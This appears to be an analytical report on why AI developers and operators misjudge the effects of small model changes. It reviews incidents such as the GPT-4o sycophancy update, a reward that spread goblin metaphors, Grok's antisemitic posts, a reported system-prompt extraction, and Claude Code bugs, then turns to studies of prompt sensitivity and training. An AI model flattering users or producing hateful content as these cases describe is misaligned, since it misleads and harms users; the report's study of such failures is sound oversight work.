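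But OpenAI only needed to test the combination it was releasing, and it did. The tests missed the problem because none of those used to decide on the release tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A model that flatters people is likely to do well in such a trial, so the fault may have looked like an improvement.

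OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions, and so misjudged the update's effect despite a partial warning from people whose job was to give one.

The release reached all intended users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had learned from user feedback and internal monitoring that the model was not behaving as expected. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle".

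Fortune also reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt used with the update and compared it with the one used after the rollback. He suggested that the differences could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI edited the prompt as part of its response, so the comparison cannot show whether a difference caused the problem or was part of the fix. OpenAI itself attributes the problem to training.

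#### Goblins

A much less harmful side effect took months to trace. OpenAI let ChatGPT users choose among several personalities, including one called "Nerdy", and trained its models to follow them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward signal for Nerdy was meant to encourage a playful style, but without the staff's knowledge it also gave particularly high scores to metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

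OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked them to check for "goblin" too. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. No test score had dropped and no training metric had spiked. The increase didn't look especially alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the first link to the cause only after GPT-5.4 brought a bigger one.

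The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. Those shares imply that goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Staff then compared training outputs that mentioned creatures with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

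OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins also became more common without that personality, by nearly the same proportion. Outside the rewarded setting, a rare habit can become many times more common and still be hard to notice. OpenAI thinks later training helped the habit spread, because the company reused some of the model's outputs as training examples. As with insecure code, a behaviour learned in one setting appeared in others.

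OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which showed the same habit, so it added an instruction against the habit to the prompt of Codex, its programming assistant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and became public on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before OpenAI had explained it.

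### Instructions and settings

Nobody can see directly how retraining has changed a model, so surprises are perhaps to be expected. But specialists have also misjudged the effects of changes to system prompts and reasoning settings, even though a system prompt is ordinary text and a reasoning setting has a plain label.

Two changes Anthropic made to Claude Code in spring 2026, a lower default reasoning effort and a length limit, show different errors. Staff forecast the effect of lower reasoning effort roughly correctly and explained the change in a message in the product, but users objected to the tradeoff. After the complaints, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, yet most people kept the medium default until the company reversed it. Those who complained may have cared more about intelligence than other users did, or many users may never change a default. Either way, staff mainly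 misjudged what users preferred, rather than how sensitive the model was to the setting.

The length limit is a clearer case of unforeseen sensitivity, because staff expected no drop in quality and their tests before release found none. Anthropic attributes the drop to the limit in combination with other prompt changes, so this may be another joint effect.

xAI's trouble with Grok in July 2025 appears to belong here too, although the evidence is thinner. In the same week that the company was revising the chatbot's instructions about political incorrectness, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI attributed the posts to instructions that had been active for about 16 hours, and not to the underlying model. One of the *Nature* referees saw a striking similarity to the model trained on insecure code, and raised the possibility that emergent misalignment had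 occurred outside the laboratory. If xAI's explanation is right, the instructions were enough by themselves. It is unclear what its staff had expected them to do.

### Software faults and unauthorised edits

Other incidents look the same to users but provide little evidence of whether developers understand a model's sensitivity. A developer who plans to replace configuration c with c′ predicts the shift B(c′) − B(c). If a programming error or another person's edit puts c″ into service instead, users experience B(c″) − B(c), which doesn't test the developer's prediction. That prediction may have been accurate.

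Anthropic made such an error on 26 March 2026. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so the model can refer back to it. To speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, engineers meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug deleted it on every later turn as well. The assistant became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

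A larger group of faults affected Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour.
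- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English reply.
- In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The system sometimes discarded the most probable token.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and began investigating only in late August. Its tests did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company fixed the first bug on 4 September and the second on 2 September. It rolled back the code behind the third on 4 September for one model and on 12 September for another. Anthropic's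 incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

These were ordinary software faults, but the third also involved a wrong prediction about a small change. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug. They had misunderstood the software around the model rather than the model itself.

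In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated posts. xAI said that somebody had modified the chatbot's system prompt without authorisation and circumvented the company's review process. Whoever made the edit may have been surprised by how often Grok raised the subject, but nobody has published what that person expected. The rest of the company did not know about the edit, so for them the incident was a failure of access control rather than of prediction.

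### The cases compared

| Case | What staff expected | Tests before release | First signs of trouble | Time until reversal or fix | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A subtle improvement in personality | Good results; some expert testers uneasy | Expert testers, then users and internal monitoring | About 3 days to a first remedy, 5 to full rollback | Unforeseen sensitivity, and a discounted warning |
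| Goblins, November 2025 to April 2026 | A playful style in one personality | No warning from test scores or training metrics | Users' complaints and a safety researcher | About 4 months from first measurement to removal of the personality; the habit persisted in GPT-5.5 | Unforeseen sensitivity |
| Claude Code reasoning effort, March 2026 | Slightly lower intelligence, much less delay | Agreed with the forecast | Users | 34 days | Misjudged preference |
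| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | Shorter replies, same quality | No regression | Engineers investigating users' complaints | 4 days | Unforeseen sensitivity |
| Grok instructions, July 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Users | About 16 hours | Probably unforeseen sensitivity |
| Claude Code lost reasoning, March 2026 | Faster return to idle sessions | Passed | Users | 15 days | Software fault |
| Three Claude bugs, August 2025 | No change in quality | Did not capture the problem | Users | 8 to 30 days | Software faults, one with a wrong prediction |
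| Grok prompt edit, May 2025 | Not applicable | Review circumvented | Users | About a day | Unauthorised edit |

Of the four cases where sensitivity was unforeseen, or probably so, two involved training rewards and two involved written instructions, so either way of changing a model can have unexpected effects. In the GPT-4o and goblin cases, staff overlooked the behaviour that changed. In the length-limit case, they were monitoring quality, but their tests were too narrow to detect the loss.

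Developers took longest to detect shifts that were small, affected only some users or overlapped with other changes. Anthropic's three problems in spring 2026 began on different dates and affected different groups of users, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days because it was obvious and reached many people at once. How quickly a company reverses a change is therefore a poor measure of how well its staff understood it.

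### How often are experts surprised?

These cases cannot answer that question. Companies rarely publish an account of a change that did what they expected, and a researcher who fine-tunes a model and finds nothing odd seldom writes a paper about it. If s is the share of all changes that surprise their makers, and developers write up a fraction u of the surprises and a fraction v of the other changes, then:

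Share of surprises among published cases = s·u / (s·u + (1 − s)·v)

Suppose developers write up half of the changes that surprise them but only one in a thousand of the others. If 1% of changes surprise them, surprises will make up about 83% of the published cases. If 20% do, surprises will make up about 99%. The published cases would look almost the same to a reader in both scenarios, although developers are wrong twenty times as often in the second.

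Estimating the true rate requires knowing how many changes developers made, and the companies disclose very little about that. OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the withdrawn update was one of the five and the others went as planned, the rate was 20%, but with only five cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. Each update also combined many smaller adjustments, so the rate per adjustment could be far lower. The other four updates may also have had side effects that nobody noticed.

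Selection also affects the evidence about testing. Tests missed or failed to stop nearly every problem in the table, but a problem that tests catch before release doesn't become an incident. The published cases would look like this whether testing prevented 99% of harmful changes or far fewer.

Some surprises are also easier to discover than others. Staff could count uses of the word "goblin". If a new version of a model became slightly more willing to agree with customers who claimed refunds they weren't owed, staff would have no single word to count, and the customers who benefited would have little reason to complain. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent shifts that are conspicuous, annoying or funny.

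What staff expected is also uncertain, because companies described their expectations after they knew the outcome, and a company may prefer to present a mistake as unforeseeable. Actions taken at the time are better evidence. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update without an announcement, which fits its claim that it expected little change. Anthropic told users about the lower reasoning effort before they complained, which fits its claim that it expected a visible trade-off. To measure developers' foresight, a company would have to record a prediction before every change, including routine ones, and later compare all the predictions with the results.

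## Why do people misjudge sensitivity?

Operators may misjudge the effects of small changes for at least four reasons. They may expect a model to treat a reworded instruction as a person would, draw conclusions from too few trials, overlook parts of the configuration they cannot see, or assume that the effects of separate changes add up. Each explanation combines a fact about AI systems, which has reasonable support, with a claim about people, which is largely conjecture. Testing the claims about people would mean removing one cause at a time and measuring whether operators' predictions improved, which none of the studies below did.

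| Possible cause | Tested | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a model to respond to wording as a person does | Some changes of wording affect models and people differently | Operators predict the effect of an edit by imagining a human reader |
| Running too few trials | Small samples often hide large shifts, and many users test very little | More trials would make operators' later predictions more accurate |
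| Hidden configuration | Users cannot see much of it, and other people change it | Operators blame the model, or their own edit, for what hidden instructions cause |
| Interacting changes | Effects fail to add up in some models | Operators predict by adding up separate effects |

### Expecting a model to read as a person does

A new colleague will probably do the same thing whether a manager says "keep it short" or "be brief". According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), users of many applications expect the same consistency from language models. He, Shorrer and Xia found that people expect an AI system to choose much as humans do, which gives this claim some indirect support, though their finding did not concern wording.

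Expecting models to respond as people do causes errors only where the two respond differently. *Position* (2026) points out that current models are still sensitive to paraphrases. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the structural novelty of what models write, Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original wording of a request and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five paraphrases. Each paraphrase produced only ten responses, so part of the range may be due to chance. But the wording of a question can change people's answers too, as survey researchers have long known.

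Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and models the same instructions for labelling texts, a basic version and others that each changed one feature of it. The five models were all open, the largest being Llama-3.3-70B, and each labelled every text 100 times under every version. People did two tasks, rating offensiveness and naming an emotion, with the basic instruction and nine altered versions for each. Ten people in the United States labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task.

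The researchers measured how far each altered version moved the distribution of labels, using a divergence score that is zero when two distributions match. The table gives the five models' average score, then whether people's answers changed significantly.

| Change to the instruction | Offensiveness: models / people | Emotion: models / people |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale with different steps | 0.47 / yes | Not tested on people |
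| Labels of different intensity | 0.33 / yes | Not tested on people |
| Labels replaced by synonyms | Not tested on people | 0.42 / yes |
| Request for a confidence score | 0.35 / yes | 0.16 / no |
| Definitions added | 0.27 / yes | 0.11 / no |
| Labels in a different order | 0.27 / yes | 0.21 / no |
| Labels in capitals | 0.25 / no | 0.15 / no |
| Misspelt labels | 0.23 / no | 0.25 / yes |
| Request for an explanation | Not tested on people | 0.18 / no |
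| Request to be careful | 0.09 / no | 0.07 / yes |
| Different conjunction | 0.06 / no | 0.03 / no |

Capital letters are the clearest example of a change that affected only the models. New labels affected both people and models, since people choosing from a different set of answers will give different answers. The request to be careful changed people's emotion labels but had little effect on the models. An employee who adds "Be careful with refunds" might therefore expect a model to respond as a human colleague would, but see almost no change.

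Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed label order affect people less than models. Their significance tests only partly support this, because reversing the labels changed people's ratings of offensiveness, and misspelt labels changed their choice of emotion. The tests also find effects too easily, because they treat all answers as independent although each person labelled 20 texts, and 18 tests at the 5% level will produce about one false positive on average. On the other hand, some participants may have stopped reading the instruction once they knew the task, which would make people look less sensitive than they are.

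The average divergence was higher for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), but this doesn't mean that people were more sensitive, because groups of ten differ a great deal by chance. If a text divides people evenly between two labels, two groups of ten with identical instructions will split differently 82% of the time. The human scores also barely varied between versions, with a standard deviation of 0.03 against 0.14 for the models, as expected if most of the divergence were chance. That contrast is partly a result of the design, since the researchers chose six of the nine altered versions in each task because they had caused the largest, middling or smallest shifts in the models.

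People therefore predict the effects of some changes fairly well and others poorly. They will often be right to assume that a paraphrase is harmless. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested whether models' preferences changed with the wording of a question and with the deployment context. Rewording produced significant differences in 10% of the comparisons, while changing the context did so in 37%. If this is typical, an operator who worries about synonyms but moves a tested prompt into a new product without checking it is overlooking the larger risk.

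### Too few trials

Suppose an edit raises the rate of some fault from 5% to 20% of runs. The employee makes the edit, tries the assistant five times and sees no fault. The probability of this is:

(1 − 0.20)⁵ = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A fourfold increase in the fault therefore goes unseen one time in three. Five clean runs also leave room for a much worse result. The usual 95% upper bound is the fault rate p at which five clean runs would still happen 5% of the time:

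(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

The test is compatible with a fault in up to about 45% of runs. To bring that upper limit below 5%, the employee would need 59 clean runs in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

Running the old prompt five times as well doesn't help much. With true rates of 5% and 20%, the new prompt will show more faults than the old one about 58% of the time. The two will show equally many about 34% of the time, and the old prompt will look worse in the remaining 8%. To tell the two rates apart reliably, the employee needs n runs of each version, where:

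n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Filling in the numbers gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.16) / 0.0225 ≈ 72.3

The employee therefore needs 73 runs of each version, or 146 in total. At half a minute per reply, reading them all to test a single edit would take over an hour. The formula is an approximation, and stricter tests require somewhat more runs. It also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conversations the assistant will face. Sending the same refund request 73 times would give a good estimate for that request but very little information about other customers.

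Small samples can also make a harmless edit look harmful. If the fault rate stays at 5%, five runs after the edit will show more faults than five runs before it 18% of the time, and fewer faults equally often. Small samples therefore explain why operators' beliefs about sensitivity are inaccurate better than they explain any general tendency to underestimate it. When faults are rare, though, small samples are usually reassuring. Five runs will show no faults 77% of the time if the fault rate is 5%, and 95% of the time if it is 1%.

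How much should five clean runs reassure someone? Suppose the employee thinks it equally likely that the edit left the rate at 5% or raised it to 20%. After five clean runs, the probability that the rate rose should be:

0.33 / (0.33 + 0.77) ≈ 0.30

The test result only reduces the probability of harm from 50% to 30%, so an employee who now feels certain that the edit is safe is much more confident than the test justifies. Hong and Roth observed a similar gap when explanations raised participants' confidence but hardly improved their accuracy.

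Small samples certainly give unreliable estimates, and Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed that people without AI expertise generalise from single examples and test too narrowly. It is less clear how much this affects an operator's predictions about a new prompt before running it. Running too few trials could distort those predictions only indirectly, by leaving the operator with false beliefs about earlier edits. To find out, researchers could randomly assign operators to see either five or 100 runs of each past edit, then ask both groups to predict the effects of new edits.

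### Configuration that operators cannot see

Many operators edit one part of a configuration without being able to read the rest. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English-speaking users about system prompts. Of these, 43.1% knew that system prompts existed, 45% had suspected it and only 11.9% had been completely unaware. These are self-reports, and people can easily overstate what they had suspected. The participants also used AI fairly often and rated their knowledge of it at 62 out of 100 on average. Still, the result suggests that few regular users misjudge a system because they never considered that it might have hidden instructions.

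Users can know that a chatbot has a system prompt without knowing what it contains. Neumann and colleagues analysed 1,309 official, leaked and shared prompts and sorted their instructions into seven topics, including the assistant's role, tone, safety rules and technical environment. A user who tells a chatbot what tone to use may therefore be adding to or contradicting the platform's instructions about tone.

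Hidden instructions can also change. Anthropic's published prompts for Claude at first allowed creative writing with sexual or violent themes under certain conditions, but within months they prohibited graphic sexual or violent writing. A user who had learned Claude's limits from earlier chats would then have had an outdated idea of what it would write.

If the hidden part changes at the same time as the visible part, the operator sees only the combined effect. Let B(v, h) be the rate of a behaviour with visible instructions v and hidden instructions h. When both change, the shift is:

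B(v′, h′) − B(v, h) = [B(v′, h′) − B(v, h′)] + [B(v, h′) − B(v, h)]

The first bracket is the effect of the operator's edit under the new hidden instructions, and the second is the effect of the change to those instructions. Suppose the rate of undue refund promises rises by seven percentage points in the week of the employee's edit, and the platform's change to the hidden instructions caused six of those points. An employee who doesn't know about that change will probably blame the edit for all seven, and may then avoid similar edits that would have done little harm.

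Neumann and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which users attribute a behaviour to the model when the system prompt causes it. Their survey asked about preferences and perceptions, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It does suggest that some users know they can't reliably predict the effects of their changes. Although 78.9% of participants wanted some influence over system prompts, only 8.3% wanted unrestricted editing. One participant wrote, "I would not feel confident on what my changes would do".

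People also misjudge sensitivity when nothing is hidden from them, so hidden configuration cannot be the whole explanation. Participants in Karny and colleagues' studies wrote or read the system prompt and still misjudged the resulting traits, and developers with full access have released changes whose effects surprised them. Neumann and colleagues point out that models do not reliably follow system prompts, especially in long conversations or when instructions are complex. Publishing every hidden instruction would help operators find contradictions and notice changes, but they would still not know what the instructions do.

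### Effects that do not add up

An operator who has tried two edits separately may expect their effects to add up when both are made, but they do so only if the edits do not interact. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on prompts that ask for computer code. The study combined three output formats (free-form code, or code wrapped in JSON or XML), three personas (none, a developer or a senior expert) and three levels of urgency (none, a request for thoroughness, or an emergency with jobs at stake). Five OpenAI models answered 164 programming problems once under each of the 27 combinations, and automated tests checked the code.

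For each prompt that combined all three kinds of instruction, the researchers calculated the interaction, which is the actual success rate minus the rate predicted from the instructions' separate effects. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with the plain prompt and 79.3% when it also had to use JSON. Adding the separate effects of JSON, the expert persona and the request for thoroughness to the plain-prompt rate gives a prediction of 85.4%. The model solved 73.2% with all three, so the interaction was −12.2 points. Its success rate was at least 3 points below the prediction for all eight combinations of three instructions. The two GPT-4.1 models showed no such pattern, with average interactions of +1.7 and +1.3 points.

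Jadhav and colleagues call this result degradation, but 73.2% is almost exactly what the model achieved with the plain prompt. Together, the instructions did no net harm, but they lost the benefit they had brought separately. An operator who had tested each one alone would have been disappointed by the combination, but no worse off than at the start.

The eight shortfalls also provide less evidence than they seem to, because they share a baseline. If Y(base) is the success rate with the plain prompt, and Y(f), Y(p) and Y(u) are the rates with one instruction each, the prediction is:

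Y(f) + Y(p) + Y(u) − 2 × Y(base)

If chance made the baseline three points too low, every prediction would be six points too high, and all eight combinations would seem to fall six points short. An error of three points is not unusual with 164 problems and one answer to each. The paper does report a significant difference for GPT-4o-mini, but it compares the model's best result with one instruction to its worst with three, and two extremes will usually differ. Järviniemi and colleagues' test of unsanctioned behaviour is better evidence of interactions, since the separate effects of all the features they varied accounted on average for only about half of the predictable variation.

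Combinations soon outnumber the tests anyone can run. *TCARD* (2026) describes a case with a limit of 21 evaluation runs and 15 optional prompt components, which allow 455 sets of three. Testing carefully chosen combinations can still identify components that usually help or hurt, but most sets remain untested.

Interactions may also explain some of the errors in predicting traits. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a model's role, its style and the context of a dialogue can amplify, weaken or transform a trait that the prompt requests. If so, someone might know what "be warm" does in a general assistant but misjudge what it does in one that collects debts. It is unknown whether operators add up the separate effects in their heads or never think about combinations at all. Both would lead to similar mistakes but call for different remedies.

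### Pilots and automatic flight modes

Researchers studied similar misjudgements in aviation long before language models existed. An airliner's flight management system can fly a programmed route by itself. It has many modes, which are sets of rules for controlling speed, height or direction, and it sometimes switches modes without a command from the pilot. The pilot has to know which mode is active and what the system will do next.

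Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, first surveyed pilots and observed their training, and found that standard tasks were not a major source of difficulty. To examine the remaining difficulties, they designed a simulated flight of about 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco for 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had considerable experience flying the Boeing 737-300 for an airline, and six were about to finish a stage of their training on it.

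The researchers built the flight around situations that could expose gaps in pilots' mental models. They asked participants to predict what the system would do if the pilot demanded too steep a climb in one mode. (It switches to another mode to keep a safe airspeed.) Another question was whether the aircraft would still level off at the selected altitude if the other pilot pulled on the control yoke during a climb. Before a change such as levelling off, participants also had to say which mode indications they expected.

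The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but they had gaps in their understanding that could matter in unusual situations with little time to think. Because Sarter and Woods deliberately concentrated on known problem areas, their results don't show how often such gaps cause trouble on ordinary flights. Still, people can use a system competently every day and be unable to predict some of its behaviour, and the shop's employee may well be in the same position.

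### Comparing a mental model with the machine

A mental model doesn't have to be complete. Pilots need not know how the software works as long as their simplified version leads to the right prediction whenever it matters. Degani and Heymann (2002), in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, developed a way to check this by comparing two descriptions, one of the machine and one of what its user believes. In simplified notation, the machine in state s moves to state δ(s, e) after an event e, such as a button press or reaching a certain speed. The user's model moves from state u to μ(u, e). If m(s) is the user's name for machine state s, the model is adequate when:

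m(δ(s, e)) = μ(m(s), e), for every state the machine can reach and every event

The check starts both descriptions in matching states and applies each possible event to find cases where the states no longer match. In those cases, the user may believe that the machine is in one mode when it is in another, expect a change that will not happen, or fail to expect one that will.

Sarter and Woods, for example, asked pilots how they would abort a take-off at about 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle controls engine thrust by moving the thrust levers. Below 64 knots, if the pilot pulls the levers back without disengaging the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. From 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

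| Machine state | Pilot pulls the levers back | What a pilot with one "take-off" state predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 64 knots | Levers move forward again | Levers stay back |
| 64 knots or above | Levers stay back | Levers stay back |

This pilot's mental model fails the test because it combines two states in which the same action has different results. The pilot could correct the model by learning the 64-knot threshold. Alternatively, a rule to disengage the autothrottle in every aborted take-off would make the simple model safe without adding detail, because the difference between the two states would no longer matter.

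This test depends on a finite set of modes and documented rules for moving between them, which language models lack. The manufacturer of a cockpit system can document those rules, and with 20 modes and 15 possible events, for example, a computer has only 300 transitions to check. For a language model, even a vocabulary of just 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ possible five-word additions to a system prompt, and nobody has a table of what each one does. The developer can't supply the rules either, because training produces the model's behaviour without anyone writing them down.

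Chance also changes what it means for a mental model to be right. A pilot can rely on the 64-knot rule on every take-off, but an employee can at best learn how often an assistant will do something. The formal test therefore has to allow some error instead of requiring equality. The employee's model is good enough if, across the kinds of edit the employee makes, the predicted shift is close enough to the actual shift for the decision at hand. Researchers can estimate this from a sample of edits but can't prove it for all of them, and the estimate may not hold for a new model version.

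The formal method still applies to the ordinary software around a language model. For example, the shop's software might issue a refund whenever a reply contains the word "approved". That rule has few states and events, so the shop could write down what the employee believes about it and check every case, which it could not do for the model that writes the replies.

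## Does training help?

An employer could warn operators that small changes can matter, teach them rules about where a particular system fails, let them practise predicting its behaviour with feedback, or train them to test every edit. A brief search found no trials from 2025 or 2026 that train people to predict how a language model responds to changed prompts or settings. The studies below taught people when to rely on an AI system whose configuration stayed the same, so they are only indirect evidence about operators who edit prompts.

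*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave this kind of training to two models. The researchers changed parts of prompts, ran the models again and recorded whether the answers changed. They then trained each model on the results to predict whether an edit would change its own answer. Both became substantially better at judging this when the edit removed a hint from the prompt.

People could do the same exercise by reading an edit, predicting its effect and then seeing the measured result. But a model can practise on far more cases than an employee has time for. The paper also describes the skills models gained from earlier training of this kind as narrow, carrying over, for example, from one hint format to another.

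### Teaching people where a system fails

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, designed a short course to take before working with an AI system, which researchers call onboarding. They assumed that a person facing a new case recalls similar cases from training and does what worked there, and otherwise follows old habits. An algorithm then chose the teaching examples for a simulated student who learns this way:

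1. For each case in a large set with known answers, work out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. This determines whether the person should answer or leave the case to the AI.
2. For each case, find how far its lesson extends to similar cases before the right decision changes.
3. Calculate how many errors the student would avoid by learning each case and its neighbourhood, and add the most useful one to the course.
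4. Repeat, taking account of what the student has already learned, until the course is long enough.

Let L(∅) be the student's errors without teaching, L(D) the errors after the chosen course and L(D\*) the errors after the best possible course of the same length. If all cases in each neighbourhood call for the same decision, the researchers prove that:

L(∅) − L(D) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · (L(∅) − L(D\*))

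The chosen course therefore removes at least 63% as many errors as the best one would. If a student makes 40 errors without teaching and the best course would leave 10, the chosen course leaves at most about 21. The guarantee doesn't extend to real people, who may not learn as the simulated student does.

The researchers tested the method on 150 online workers, split into three groups of 50. Workers either answered questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or handed the questions to a simulated AI, which was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. The group taught by the method worked through nine examples. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting cases, and wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI. They then answered 15 questions without feedback.

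Only 25 of the 50 participants who took the new course wrote the correct rules, although the AI's errors depended entirely on the topic. In a second group, which studied examples chosen by an older method, 14 of 50 did. The new course did not improve overall performance: those who took it scored 58.2 out of 100 for the overlap between their answers and the correct ones, compared with 57.6 in the untaught group. The untaught group had an advantage, because its members could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Participants who wrote correct rules scored nine points higher than the rest of their group, but careful workers may be better at both writing rules and answering questions.

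The course may also have helped less because the researchers chose its examples without knowing the participants' strengths. In one of their simulations, untaught students were 16.7 percentage points below the best achievable accuracy. Students who learned, with some noise, from examples chosen without such information were 15.1 points below it. When the teaching algorithm had information about students' strengths and habits, they were 6.4 points below.

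#### Ready-made rules

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave people rules instead of asking them to write their own. They first recorded how 25 people judged whether blurred road images contained a traffic light, with and without an AI's help. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar images in which people would do better if they always used the AI, or always ignored it:

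Gain = errors people made − errors they would make under the rule

Suppose people make 30 errors on 100 night-time images and the AI makes 18. The rule "use the AI" then has a gain of 12. The algorithm adds the group with the largest gain, updates the expected errors and searches again. It also limits the size of each group and requires that the same decision be right for most images in the group.

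A language model then describes each group from examples inside and outside it. To improve a description, the algorithm finds an image outside the group that matches the description too well and one inside that matches it poorly, then prompts the model to try again. In one case, the first description mentioned a highway at night but not that the road was empty. The model added this detail after receiving the caption of an image outside the group that showed a busy city street.

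Participants judged an image from each group, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the description and the rule. They repeated the lessons they had got wrong. The 50 people who took the course were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for the 50 who used the AI without the course (p = 0.042 after adjustment for several tests). The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time.

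People who took a simpler course, which used another algorithm's groups and left out the descriptions, scored 80.4%. This was not a significant improvement over no course, which Mozannar and colleagues take as evidence that their own course did more than make people familiar with the task. However, the 2.2-point gap between the two courses could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, so practice with feedback may explain part of the benefit.

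The course made no difference when people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older language model. They scored 74.4% with the course and 75.0% without it. The model was much better than people at these questions, and its explanations sometimes included uncertainty, so there may have been little left to teach. Still, this was the only one of these onboarding experiments to use a language model.

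### Describing failures in writing

Written descriptions take less time than a course. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked 225 online workers to detect fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and another 25 saw the answers along with descriptions of the AI's weaknesses. A description might state that the AI was only 20% accurate on the type of case the worker was judging.

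The AI was a mock-up with planned errors. Participants heard that it was 90% accurate, but it was right in only 22 of the 30 cases each person saw. It got 19 of the 20 ordinary cases right, but only two of the five cases of one difficult type and one of the five cases of another.

People with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher on any task than that of people who saw only the AI's answers. Descriptions helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker, where people with only the AI's answers tended to follow its mistakes and people with descriptions did significantly better.

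In the review task, the descriptions warned that the AI did badly on short reviews and on those with many exclamation marks. This didn't help, probably because participants couldn't tell which of those reviews were fake. The shop's employee is in a better position, because an employee who knows that instructions about length can affect refund replies can read those replies and recognise a promise that shouldn't have been made. But Cabrera and colleagues displayed each description beside the case it applied to, so their results don't show whether people would remember a warning until they needed it.

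### Which errors people can learn

How much people learn also depends on the pattern of the system's errors. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had online workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Participants could accept its answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button to get the correct answer for no reward. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average only when:

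4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.8

The objects were random, so participants could do well only by learning when Marvin failed. They earned more when it failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features. Bansal and colleagues conclude that errors are easier to learn when they occur every time a condition holds than when they occur only some of the time.

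One participant took about 45 rounds to work out that Marvin failed on all small circles, regardless of colour. The participant first learned to distrust only the small red ones, then made several costly mistakes on small blue ones. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove spam, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

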